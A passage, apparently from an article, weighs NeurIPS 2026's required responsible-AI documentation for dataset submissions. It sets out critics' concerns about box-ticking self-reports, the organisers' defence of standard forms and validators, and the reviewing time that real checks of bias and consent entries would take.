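Critics worry that authors will fill in whatever gets a paper accepted. Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that documentation and audits, including those that use their own criteria, can become box-ticking instead of reflection. Winata and colleagues object that the NeurIPS rules mainly require descriptions and don't measure quality. The conference has had trouble with self-reporting elsewhere. In its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, so many papers seemed to break its policy on AI-generated text that NeurIPS called relying on authors' declarations "insufficient".

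The organisers reply that a standard form at least makes omissions visible and gives reviewers something specific to check. Software can then check routine matters, such as whether the files load, leaving reviewers more time for the content. NeurIPS accepts that its earlier guidance was unclear in places, especially on licences, and Vanschoren and colleagues introduced an online editor and a validator along with the 2026 rule. The organisers have also suggested a section on "demonstrated impact", in which authors would connect features of the dataset to results.

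This is a good defence of the entries that software or a quick look can verify, but a weaker one of those on biases, consent and social impact, where checking an answer takes time and knowledge of the data. Bhardwaj and colleagues needed about an hour per dataset to assess the documentation alone, and they propose a dedicated documentation reviewer. Assigning one to each of 1,995 submissions would take roughly 2,000 hours a year, not including any time to check labels.

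NeurIPS sent out its 2026 decisions on 24 September, but no figures on the new RAI entries seem to have appeared by early December. A high completion rate would mean little, because authors risk rejection if they leave an entry blank. A more useful check would have specialists compare each entry in a random sample of accepted datasets with the data, the paper and the annotators' instructions.
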